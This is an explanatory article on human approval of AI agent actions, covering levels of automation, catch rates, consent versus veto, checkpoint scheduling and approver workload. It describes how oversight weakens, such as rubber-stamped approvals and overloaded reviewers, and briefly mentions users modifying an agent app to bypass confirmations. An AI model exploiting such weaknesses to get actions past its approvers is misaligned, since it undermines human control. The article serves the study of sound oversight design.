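# Human approval of AI-proposed actions: workload, automation surprise and trust calibration

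## What a person does when a system asks for approval

In human approval of machine-proposed actions, an automated system works out what to do next, proposes it, and waits for a person to accept or reject it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians have worked with such systems for decades. More recently, so have users of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks by operating other software. The system's message proposing an action is an approval request, and the person who answers it is the approver.

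Approval is one kind of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge it by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. By that standard, an approval step works only if the approver stops some harmful actions that would otherwise have gone ahead.

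In an invented example, AI agents at a company's operations desk manage servers, customer accounts and payments, and they need approval from the person on duty before changing anything. The agents propose 600 actions in an eight-hour shift, an average of one every 48 seconds. The person should reject six of them, or 1%. Carefully reviewing one proposal takes 40 seconds.

One of the 600 requests concerns an order-processing server whose disk is nearly full. An agent detects this, searches for large files, finds a folder of old logs and proposes deleting it. It sends an approval request and waits. The approver reads the request and recalls the goal, which is to keep the server running without losing anything the company is obliged to retain. She checks the evidence by looking through the folder and finding out whether a copy exists elsewhere. She predicts that deleting the folder will free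 up space, but that if these are the only copies, auditors will ask next spring for records that no longer exist. Then she answers, and the agent deletes the folder or leaves it alone.

A person does almost all of the work between reading the request and answering it, and most of that work leaves no record. The system receives the same click whether the person checked for 40 seconds or two, and only the response time differs.

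Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have names for the conditions that determine whether the approver spends those 40 seconds checking and whether the check does any good. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to the time and attention they have. When it gets too high, the approver starts to skip steps, and checking the evidence is the easiest to skip because she can answer without it. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Without it, she cannot predict the effect of the deletion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it against other evidence.

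Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability, case by case. Someone who approves disk clean-ups with little checking but studies every refund is well calibrated if the agents are more reliable at clean-ups than at refunds, and badly calibrated otherwise. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. For example, an operator might approve the deletion of one folder and find that the agent has also emptied a linked folder. The term is familiar from research on airliner cockpits, including Woods and Sarter's (1998) report to NASA, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*.

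### Where approval sits among the levels of automation

The usual way to describe how much a machine does and how much it leaves to a person goes back to work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remotely controlled undersea vehicles, with their sensors and mechanical arms, at different degrees of automation. Most people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not, and, as Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains, the two men proposed a scale of levels to counter that idea. Writers usually cite a condensed form of it. The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter on air traffic control, takes its ten levels from a 1987 work by Sheridan:

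| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Deciding and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Accepting or rejecting |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | Vetoing |
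| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Learning of it, perhaps |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

An approval request belongs at level 5, management by consent, in which the system may not act until a person agrees. Level 6 is the clearest case of management by exception, in which the system acts unless a person stops or overrides it. The practical difference appears when nobody answers. If the approver is on the phone, management by consent leaves the log folder in place while the disk keeps filling, but under management by exception the folder may be gone before she hangs up. Neither default is safer for every action, so the choice between them has to depend on the action.

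The border between levels 4 and 5 also matters, mainly for interpreting the evidence. Gaube and colleagues discuss a tool that highlights suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding, while a radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the images and makes the decision. This is closer to level 4 than to level 5, because the doctor has to reach her own diagnosis, whereas the approver at the operations desk need only agree. Agreeing takes less thought than composing an answer, so findings about doctors and diagnostic tools should be applied to approval with some caution.

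Critics complain that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to pick. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers that the original work was never meant to provide any. A single number also hides the distinction between autonomy and authority, which the National Research Council takes from Sarter and Woods. An autonomous system carries out many operations without further instructions once somebody has started it. A system has authority when it can carry out functions that its operator cannot override. The Airbus A320 has authority because its pilots can override the computer's limits on how the aircraft may fly only by switching off certain flight control computers. The corresponding limits on the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 are soft, meaning that the crew can exceed them.

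The agents at the operations desk make many choices on their own but can't authorize the actions they propose. By the time a request to delete a folder reaches the approver, the agent has already chosen the server, the folder, and deletion rather than compression or a bigger disk. She can refuse the deletion, but she can't tell that the agent made those earlier choices unless the request shows them.

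### Four outcomes and four rates

A proposal is either sound or unsound, meaning wrong or harmful, and the approver either accepts or rejects it. Every decision therefore has one of four outcomes. Suppose that in one shift the approver rejects four of the six unsound proposals and, by mistake, 12 of the 594 sound ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 582 | 12 | 594 |
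| Unsound | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 584 | 16 | 600 |

The base rate is the share of proposals that are wrong or harmful (6 of 600, or 1%). The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the approver rejects (4 of 6, or 67%). The false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that she rejects (12 of 594, or about 2%). The approval rate is the share of all proposals that she accepts (584 of 600, or 97.3%).

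Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false rejection rate. Then

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*).

In this sum, the catch rate is multiplied by the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, catching every unsound proposal rather than none therefore changes the approval rate by only one percentage point. A colleague who rejects 16 sound proposals and no unsound ones has the same approval rate of 97.3%. Someone who accepts all 600 proposals is right 99% of the time but catches none of the unsound ones.

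When few proposals are bad, an accurate approver can also look unreliable. She may judge 98% of sound proposals correctly, yet be mistaken in 12 of her 16 rejections. Anyone who reviews only her rejections will find her wrong three times out of four and may ask her to be less strict.

At a real approval desk, staff can fill in only the bottom row of the table, by counting the acceptances and rejections in their logs. To fill in the other rows, someone has to establish independently which proposals were unsound, which is why organisations often report an approval rate but seldom a catch rate.

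### Why the approver may be badly placed to judge

Whether an approver catches four of the six or none depends on her skill and attention, and the job itself can reduce both. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, more bluntly called it a solution that increases the problem. Bainbridge observed that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, which usually includes making sure that the automation is working properly.

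Bainbridge argued that people recall what they know more easily the more often they use it, and that they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who only supervises has little chance to do either. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have the chance to acquire those skills. At the operations desk, an approver who spent ten years clearing disks herself knows which folders the auditors ask for, but a successor hired only to approve has had no chance to learn from deleting the wrong one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

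A decision also depends on what the person already has in mind. A plant operator keeps a running picture of the process, made up more of predictions and partly made decisions than of raw readings, and this picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly without that picture acts on minimal information. This applies almost unchanged to approval, where the approver has 40 seconds and the request may concern a server she has not thought about since last week.

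Citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour over a source on which very little happens. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the growing number of jobs that give operators great responsibility and very little to do. That describes management by exception well, since a person may watch for hours with nothing to stop. The approver at the desk gets a request every 48 seconds, so she has plenty to do, but nearly all of it is the same. Another of Bainbridge's observations fits her better. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would have to look at the instruments, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can presumably click "approve" in the same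 way.

A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the rules for a decision can be fully specified, a computer applies them faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

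That argument is a little too strong for approval, because checking an action is often much easier than finding it. The approver can see that the folder contains last year's invoices without knowing why the disk filled up, and she may know things about the company's obligations that no agent has been told. The argument does apply when there is no such shortcut, for instance when an agent proposes to redistribute traffic over 200 servers based on readings from all of them. She must then either redo the analysis or take it on faith. Redoing it adds work, which can hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions themselves anyway and then also had to check the computer's answer. Her source was a conference talk, so the study is better as an illustration than as proof.

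People who oversee an automated system tend to notice its failures later, and to cope with them less well, than people who have been doing the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Automating a task does not always reduce the person's awareness, however, and the effect depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, operators had a lower workload and higher situation awareness when the machine selected among the options, though performance improved only slightly. When person and machine drew up the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone.

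Bainbridge wrote that if a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them using methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient way. Otherwise, an approver who disagrees with a proposal cannot trace its reasoning back to the source of the disagreement. A company that installed agents for their speed will be reluctant to slow them down so that a person can spend 40 seconds reading about each action. If it keeps the approval step without slowing the agents, it risks what Gaube and colleagues call the illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

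## Choosing which actions wait for approval, and when to ask

An approver who receives fewer requests has more time to check each one. Whoever sets up the approval step controls the number of requests by choosing which actions have to wait for a person and at what points in a long task the agent should stop and ask.

### Consent, veto or neither

Some actions need a person's consent. For others, the agent only needs to announce its plan and give people time to veto it. The rest need neither, so the agent can act and leave a record. Four tests help sort actions into these groups.

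One factor in choosing which actions wait for approval is reversibility, which depends on whether someone is likely to notice a mistake while it can still be undone. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a deleted log folder within that time. But if nobody misses the logs until auditors ask for them months later, the deletion is irreversible in practice.

Severity means the worst plausible result, including for people outside the company, and it depends on how often a mistake can be repeated. A mistaken refund of £20 is trivial, but an agent that can issue refunds without limit can make the same mistake 3,000 times in a morning.

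The time available depends on how much harm waiting would do and how long the approver needs. A veto is useful only if she has time to notice the announcement and check the action. If checking takes 40 seconds, a 30-second window lets her stop the action on a hunch but not finish checking it.

Finally, the person may know something the system does not. The approver at the operations desk knows which records the company must keep. If she knew nothing relevant and couldn't find out, asking for her approval would add little but delay. A person's preferences also count as knowledge, even when a mistake would be neither severe nor irreversible. For example, only the customer knows which pair of shoes she wants. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of how agents cope with manipulative website designs, found that participants were frustrated when an agent chose among several valid options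 without consulting them, even though it asked before sensitive actions such as placing an order.

Here is how the tests apply to four actions at the desk:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Worst plausible result | Time available | What the person may know | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder of old logs | Only while a backup exists | Missing audit records | Hours | Which records the company must keep | Consent |
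| Move traffic off a server with disk errors | Yes, in minutes | A brief slowdown | About 15 minutes | That the spare server is due for maintenance | Veto |
| Restart a frozen test server | No need | A few minutes of lost work | Plenty | Very little | Neither |
| Disconnect and wipe a payments server that may have been hacked | Disconnecting, yes; wiping, no | Stolen card data, or destroyed evidence | Seconds to disconnect, hours to wipe | That a security test is under way | Disconnect at once, consent to wipe |

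The tests conflict for the payments server because both waiting and acting could be disastrous. Splitting the action resolves most of the conflict. Disconnecting the server stops any theft and is easy to reverse, so the agent can do it immediately and report it, then wait for a person's approval before wiping the server. Similarly, the agent could compress the log folder, which would free up space without destroying anything. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, includes a preference for reversible actions among the available controls.

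Consent also has to come before the action, and the person has to be able to do more than agree. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. It argues that people must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the agent, revoke its access and restore a safe state.

### What pilots prefer

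In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent to both management by exception and full automation, most often because they wanted control. They moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not very critical. Similarly, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they oversaw their agents depended on risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure.

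Time pressure and criticality correspond to two of the four tests. Workload is a more doubtful reason for switching to exception, because it is about the approver rather than the action. After the switch, she no longer has to answer each request, but she still has to notice bad actions, and she is least likely to notice them when she is busy. An action that is safe enough to go ahead unwatched when she is busy probably didn't need her consent at other times either. If it isn't safe enough, it should wait, unless waiting is more dangerous.

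The survey measured what pilots want, which may differ from what works. Pilots whose consent was required have missed conflicts in what they approved. Most respondents (78.2%) said that automation had surprised them, and many found it too easy to override, too hard to override, or both.

### The double bind of managing by exception

In the 1990s, air traffic control planners hoped that management by exception would let controllers handle more traffic. Aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their distance from one another, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tested this role before the system existed. They recruited four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, and prepared them with mocked-up pages from future handbooks. They then showed the group a static picture of a future radar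 screen, introduced a problem and asked them to solve it together under the new rules.

In the incident Dekker and Woods describe most fully, two streams of traffic are crossing when one aircraft loses its radio and altitude reporting. It has just reported starting a climb, so nobody knows how high it is. It is also unclear whether it will continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

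One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might use twice as much space as necessary. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance would flood a busy controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed, which could make things worse. The group also considered warning the other pilots, but had little to tell them because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

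The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much freedom to take from each, and these decisions depended on one another. If they intervened early, they could not yet tell which aircraft the problem would affect, so they would have to restrict many. That would slow traffic, add to their own work and be hard to justify to the pilots. If they waited for better evidence, they would have to take over a deteriorating situation with time to instruct only a few aircraft. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that neither training nor experience can remove it. A controller who intervenes early never finds out whether there would have been a problem, so she may gradually wait longer until a close call frightens her into acting early again.

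An alarm moves the decision about timing to whoever sets its threshold, and Dekker and Woods say that such thresholds are typically too early or too late. They also distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping or soon won't be. At the operations desk, a disk that is 95% full is an anomaly. The exception arises when the agent's clean-ups no longer keep up with the incoming data, and an alarm set at 95% cannot distinguish the two. Dekker and Woods would rather have the automation report continuously on how much difficulty it is having, so that the person can ask questions before she has to take over.

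This was a small exploratory study with no hard time limit for participants and no comparison run of the same incident under management by consent. It explains how management by exception can fail but does not measure how often it does. The double bind also depends on a situation that changes while the person watches. If an agent announces that it will delete a folder in an hour, the folder will be much the same after 50 minutes as after one minute, so the approver gains nothing by waiting for more evidence. A veto is therefore easier to use for a single, well-defined action than for a gradual process, such as redistributing traffic across 200 servers.

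### Experiments with several drones

Research on people who supervise several drones at once comes closer to a direct comparison. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell summarise two studies by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones per person. Management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness in one study but made no difference in the other. Cummings and Mitchell point out that these studies assigned a single level of automation to everything from steering to mission planning, which makes it hard to tell what caused the results.

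In their own experiment, they automated the steering for everyone and varied only the help with managing the mission. Twelve participants, including students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. With three versions of the display, the operator armed and fired the weapons, aided by a table of the schedule, a timeline, or a timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired whenever its preset rules allowed, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

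Operators with the veto showed signs of automation bias. Management by exception gave the best performance on several measures, but it also led to more catastrophic events in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Both results make sense, since a computer that acts without waiting for approval carries out good and bad actions equally quickly.

The experiment compared vetoing the computer's decision to fire with doing the job oneself. It did not test consent, where the computer proposes to fire and waits for agreement. Given this gap and Ruff's mixed results, the general case for requiring consent is fairly weak. The case is stronger when one mistake, such as firing on one's own side, would outweigh the time saved on all the other actions.

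### How agent products sort actions

Makers of AI agents also sort actions by risk. OpenAI documented three tiers for Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Refusal is a useful addition to the options of requiring consent, allowing a veto or doing neither. Perhaps no approver on shift should be able to authorise an agent to take certain actions, such as turning off the company's audit log.

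Other products give the person more options. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so that the person can change the details or add context. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers set a policy under which a person can approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Editing is useful when a proposal is nearly right. An approver who can only accept or reject may accept a refund to the right customer for a slightly wrong amount, because rejecting it means starting again.

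Some coding agents leave users to decide much of what needs approval. Claude Code uses lists of actions to allow, deny or ask about, while Cline lets users choose which kinds of action to approve automatically and also has a "YOLO mode". The blogger Changkun noted in early 2026 that every such product rebuilds its approval logic independently, and that some users had modified Claude's desktop application to bypass its confirmations. Users who are asked too often may therefore bypass approval altogether.

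Sorting actions by type is easy to set up but can get the risk wrong. A harmless-looking mouse click can confirm a destructive operation, as Chen, Liu and colleagues observe. A typed command usually gives the agent more direct control over files and networks but is often easier to audit. The rules therefore need to cover what the action affects as well as how the agent performs it, since the same command can delete files from a temporary folder or from the invoice archive.

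Singapore's guidance on agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. Including unusual behaviour is helpful because a fixed list of actions cannot capture it. For example, one refund may need no approval, but an agent attempting 300 refunds in ten minutes should stop and wait for it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many escalations can make the system less safe, so sending every doubtful case to a person would be a mistake.

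Operator's middle tier requires the person to watch the agent. Watching gives her a chance to step in, but unlike a request for consent, it does not hold an action until she has looked. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants who supervised the agent were less likely to fall for the manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions when the screen changed quickly.

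### When in a long task to ask

Many tasks go wrong because of an ordinary mistake early on, and sorting single actions by risk does not address this. An agent that picks the wrong date in step 3 of a travel booking may make every later reservation for the wrong week. The agent can ask for approval of its plan, each step, its progress at chosen checkpoints, or the finished result.

People already oversee agents at several of these points. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits before handing over a task, planning the task with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result.

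Approving the plan takes little effort and catches misunderstandings before they do any damage. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a low-level action. For example, "Delete logs more than a year old" may be a good plan, but the command that carries it out may target the wrong folder. Plans also change. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the work around the user's "mandate", meaning her expectations of how the agent should carry out the task, so that she oversees changes to those terms instead of approving single actions. At the operations desk, an agent with permission to free up space on one server would have to ask again before touching a second.

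Approving every step catches errors sooner, if the person really checks, but it can take longer than doing the job by hand. Approving only the end result takes almost no effort when the work has gone well, but a great deal when it hasn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents with a person involved performed better than fully autonomous ones. These findings don't settle how often an agent should ask for approval.

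### A model for placing checkpoints

Zhou, Roy and colleagues treat the timing of user checks as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?* (2026). They began by watching eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work.

The participants followed a fairly regular cycle, which Zhou and colleagues call confirm, diagnose, correct and redo. They first checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards.

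Checking more often takes more time for confirmation, but leaves fewer steps to search through and less work to redo after an error. The model selects the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time spent on confirming, searching and redoing work.

Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Write *T*(*i*, *j*) for the expected time from there to a correct finish, and *V*(*i*) for the lowest such time over all possible choices of *j*. Then

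*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirming time
+ P(no error in steps *i* + 1 to *j*) × *V*(*j*)
+ the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error is at *m*) × [time to diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to correct step *m* + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

The second line covers the case in which there is no error and the user moves on from step *j*. The third covers each step *m* where the first error might be. After the repair, she can be sure only of the steps before the error, so the remaining time is *V*(*m* − 1).

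The probabilities come from the agent's chance of success at each step. If steps 4 and 5 each succeed 85% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. The chance that the first error is at step 5 is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%. In the model, an error makes everything after it wrong until somebody fixes it. Because the task always ends with a check, a computer can start from the last step and work backwards, finding the best next checkpoint from each position.

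The paper illustrates this with a five-step task whose steps have success chances of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a state, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example ignores correction time because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found. In the published solution, a user who has verified step 1 should check again after step 2, after step 3 and at the end.

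The last of these choices illustrates the trade-off. If the user goes straight from step 3 to step 5, confirming the result takes one unit, and 72% of the time she is then finished. In 15% of cases step 4 is wrong, so she diagnoses one step, the agent redoes two, and she is back at step 3. In the remaining 13% the first error is at step 5, so she diagnoses two steps, the agent redoes one, and she is back at step 4. The expected total is about 2.4 units. Stopping after step 4 raises it to about 3.0, because the extra check adds more than it saves.

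The rest of the example is harder to reproduce. Under the printed equation, with the same inputs, going straight from step 2 to the end (about 3.2 units) is better than stopping at step 3 (about 3.7). The published solution presumably relies on a convention that the equation leaves out, so calculating a schedule for the task at hand is better than copying this one.

### Testing the checkpoints on people

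Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 participants from a university community to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each participant did every task under both arrangements, with the error in the same position each time.

Average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 with checkpoints. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but they saved more than that by spending 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because there were fewer steps to think about. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred the single check, and 77% disagreed that checkpoints disrupted their work.

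Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. This favours checking near the start of a task, when a misunderstanding can still spoil everything that follows.

The average saving probably also overstates the benefit of checkpoints, because every trial in the main comparison contained an error. Each participant did one error-free trial outside that comparison, so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time. When a run has no errors, a checkpoint can only add time. The saving across runs with and without errors would therefore be smaller than 13.54%, and it could disappear with a reliable agent.

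The model places checks according to how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it places a check after nearly every step when the chance of success per step is 70% or lower, and only at the end when the chance is 99%. If success rates differ between steps, it places more checks around the unreliable ones. Zhou and colleagues based the success rates in their experiment on agents that newer ones have since surpassed, so anyone using the method should measure their own agent's success rates.

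Simulating the agent allowed Zhou and colleagues to control its speed and errors, but nobody had to deal with an agent that misunderstood a correction or made a new mistake while repairing the old one. The only alternative they tested on people was a check at the end, so the study does not show whether checkpoints are better than approving a plan. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of overseeing an agent more broadly.

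The model also assumes that users recognise an error when they see one. In five of the 40 trials in the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as an error because the agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. In the other three, from the cooking game, participants saw that something had gone wrong but missed the original mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself. A missed error affects more than one step in the model, because once the user has verified a step, the model treats all the earlier ones as correct too.

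The model's most serious limit for an approval step is that it considers only time. It treats permanently deleting an archive as a step to redo, like badly cropping a photograph. Its fastest schedule could therefore put the next checkpoint just after the deletion, when the approver can no longer prevent it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system appears to be. At the operations desk, that means first placing a request for consent immediately before each action that fails the tests of reversibility and severity, then using the model only to schedule checks between those requests.

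## Working out how many requests a person can review

Before the system goes live, a company can calculate the demand on its approver, which is the number of requests and the time each one needs. The workload she feels also depends on her skill, how tired she is and how she goes about the job. Slides from the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) distinguish the demand a task imposes, the effort a person puts in, the performance she achieves and her own perception of the load. The company can learn about the last three only by having a person review requests.

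*Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research that found the number of aircraft under control to be the main influence on a controller's workload. But controllers change their strategy as traffic builds up, which in turn changes their workload. A few aircraft that interact in complicated ways can also overload a controller. Both points apply to approval. Five requests that affect the same server need more thought than five unrelated ones, and an approver who stops looking inside folders has reduced her workload without receiving fewer requests.

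### Occupancy and waiting

An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds. Reviewing 600 requests at 40 seconds each takes 24,000 of them, so the approver at the operations desk is busy for 83% of the shift, which is called her occupancy or utilisation. The remaining 80 minutes have to cover meals, phone calls, explaining rejections and handing over to the next person. If she takes half an hour for lunch, her occupancy over the rest of the shift is 89%.

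That would be just about manageable if a request arrived every 48 seconds. In practice, three may arrive together after several quiet minutes, and she can't use the quiet minutes to review requests that don't exist yet. Queueing theory gives an estimate of the resulting delay. In its simplest standard model, the M/M/1 queue,

mean wait before review = average review time × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the occupancy. At 600 requests the mean wait is 40 × 0.833 / 0.167, or 200 seconds. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

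| Requests per shift | Occupancy | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56% | 50 seconds |
| 500 | 69% | 91 seconds |
| 600 | 83% | 200 seconds |
| 650 | 90% | About 6 minutes |
| 700 | 97% | About 23 minutes |
| 720 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 600 requests a shift to 700 increases demand by a sixth but makes the mean wait seven times as long. A company that tests its approval step with 500 requests a shift and finds the workload manageable could therefore be surprised by how much longer the waits become when it adds a few more agents.

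The model assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, at the same average rate all day. It also assumes that one approver answers them in order without taking a break, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The results are long-run averages. If a shift of 700 requests starts with an empty queue, the average wait over that shift will be less than 23 minutes, because the queue takes more than eight hours to build up fully.

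Some real conditions are worse than those in the model, such as a network fault that can prompt 40 agents to ask for help in the same minute. Others are better, because an agent that stops work while it waits can't add a second request to the queue.

Waits depend on the spread of review times as well as the average. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, the mean wait at 600 requests would be only 100 seconds. If nine reviews in ten took 10 seconds and the tenth took 310, the average would still be 40 seconds and the occupancy still 83%, but the mean wait would be about ten minutes because requests would queue behind each long review. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, used a queueing simulation to compare designs for teams of different unmanned vehicles supervised by one person. In that simulation, average waits got worse when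 the variation in service times exceeded 40%. Sending the slow reviews to a second person might therefore help more than shaving a few seconds off the quick ones.

The least realistic assumption is that the approver spends 40 seconds on each request however many are waiting. At 700 requests, the model predicts an average queue of 34. An approver who sees 34 requests waiting will probably speed up, and the queue will then disappear, so a short queue is poor evidence that she has enough time. A better method is to measure how long a proper check takes when no other requests are waiting, and calculate the occupancy from that.

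### How many agents one person can serve

Researchers who study robots have turned the question round and asked how many machines one person can serve. They call this number the fan-out. In its original form,

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person needs to restore it. If an agent works for ten minutes between requests and each review takes 40 seconds, the fan-out (the number of agents one person can handle) is 600 / 40 + 1, or 16. Sixteen agents would keep the approver busy for the entire shift if their requests arrived in perfect rotation.

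Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the formula leaves out waiting. A machine may have to wait because the person is dealing with another machine, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Their version adds both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

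If the approver takes an average of 20 seconds to notice a request, the fan-out drops from 16 to 11. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, including wait times lowered predicted capacity by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness was the main source of delay. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated version that used management by exception, which should have reduced queuing.

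For an approval desk, the revised formula underestimates how many agents one person can handle when requests queue. With the 200-second wait from the table, it gives a fan-out of 3.5, but it would take about 17 agents, each working for ten minutes between requests, to generate 600 requests a shift with that wait. The approver loses no time to the queue, because she is reviewing one agent's request while another waits. The waiting agent is delayed, which is dangerous for a drone that is short of fuel but hardly matters for an agent clearing old logs. The approver can lose time by overlooking a request, though, if she does nothing useful while it waits.

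In earlier simulations cited by Cummings and Mitchell, one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft, depending on the level of automation. However, ASSURE (2021), a research alliance on drone safety, reported that US rules at the time prohibited one person from operating several drones at once.

### Too busy and not busy enough

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 40 seconds per review, the approver reaches 70% at 504 requests, so the planned 600 is too many by this standard. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that high utilisation was associated with longer waits caused by inefficient attention. Including this relationship made their simulation match the experimental data more accurately. In other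 simulations, teams with spare capacity could outperform teams working at or near their maximum.

The 70% figure comes from people supervising vehicles, and people reading proposals may tire at a lower or higher workload. It is still a reasonable starting point. The company in the example could plan for about 500 requests and adjust the number after a trial.

Cutting the load much further can cause other problems. AFIT's slides list boredom, loss of situation awareness and reduced alertness as possible effects of having too little to do, and Cummings and Mitchell also mention complacency. But in an experiment where operators supervised unmanned vehicles during long periods of low workload, performance did not necessarily suffer. Operators tended to stay busy for a similar share of the time even when the amount of required work differed.

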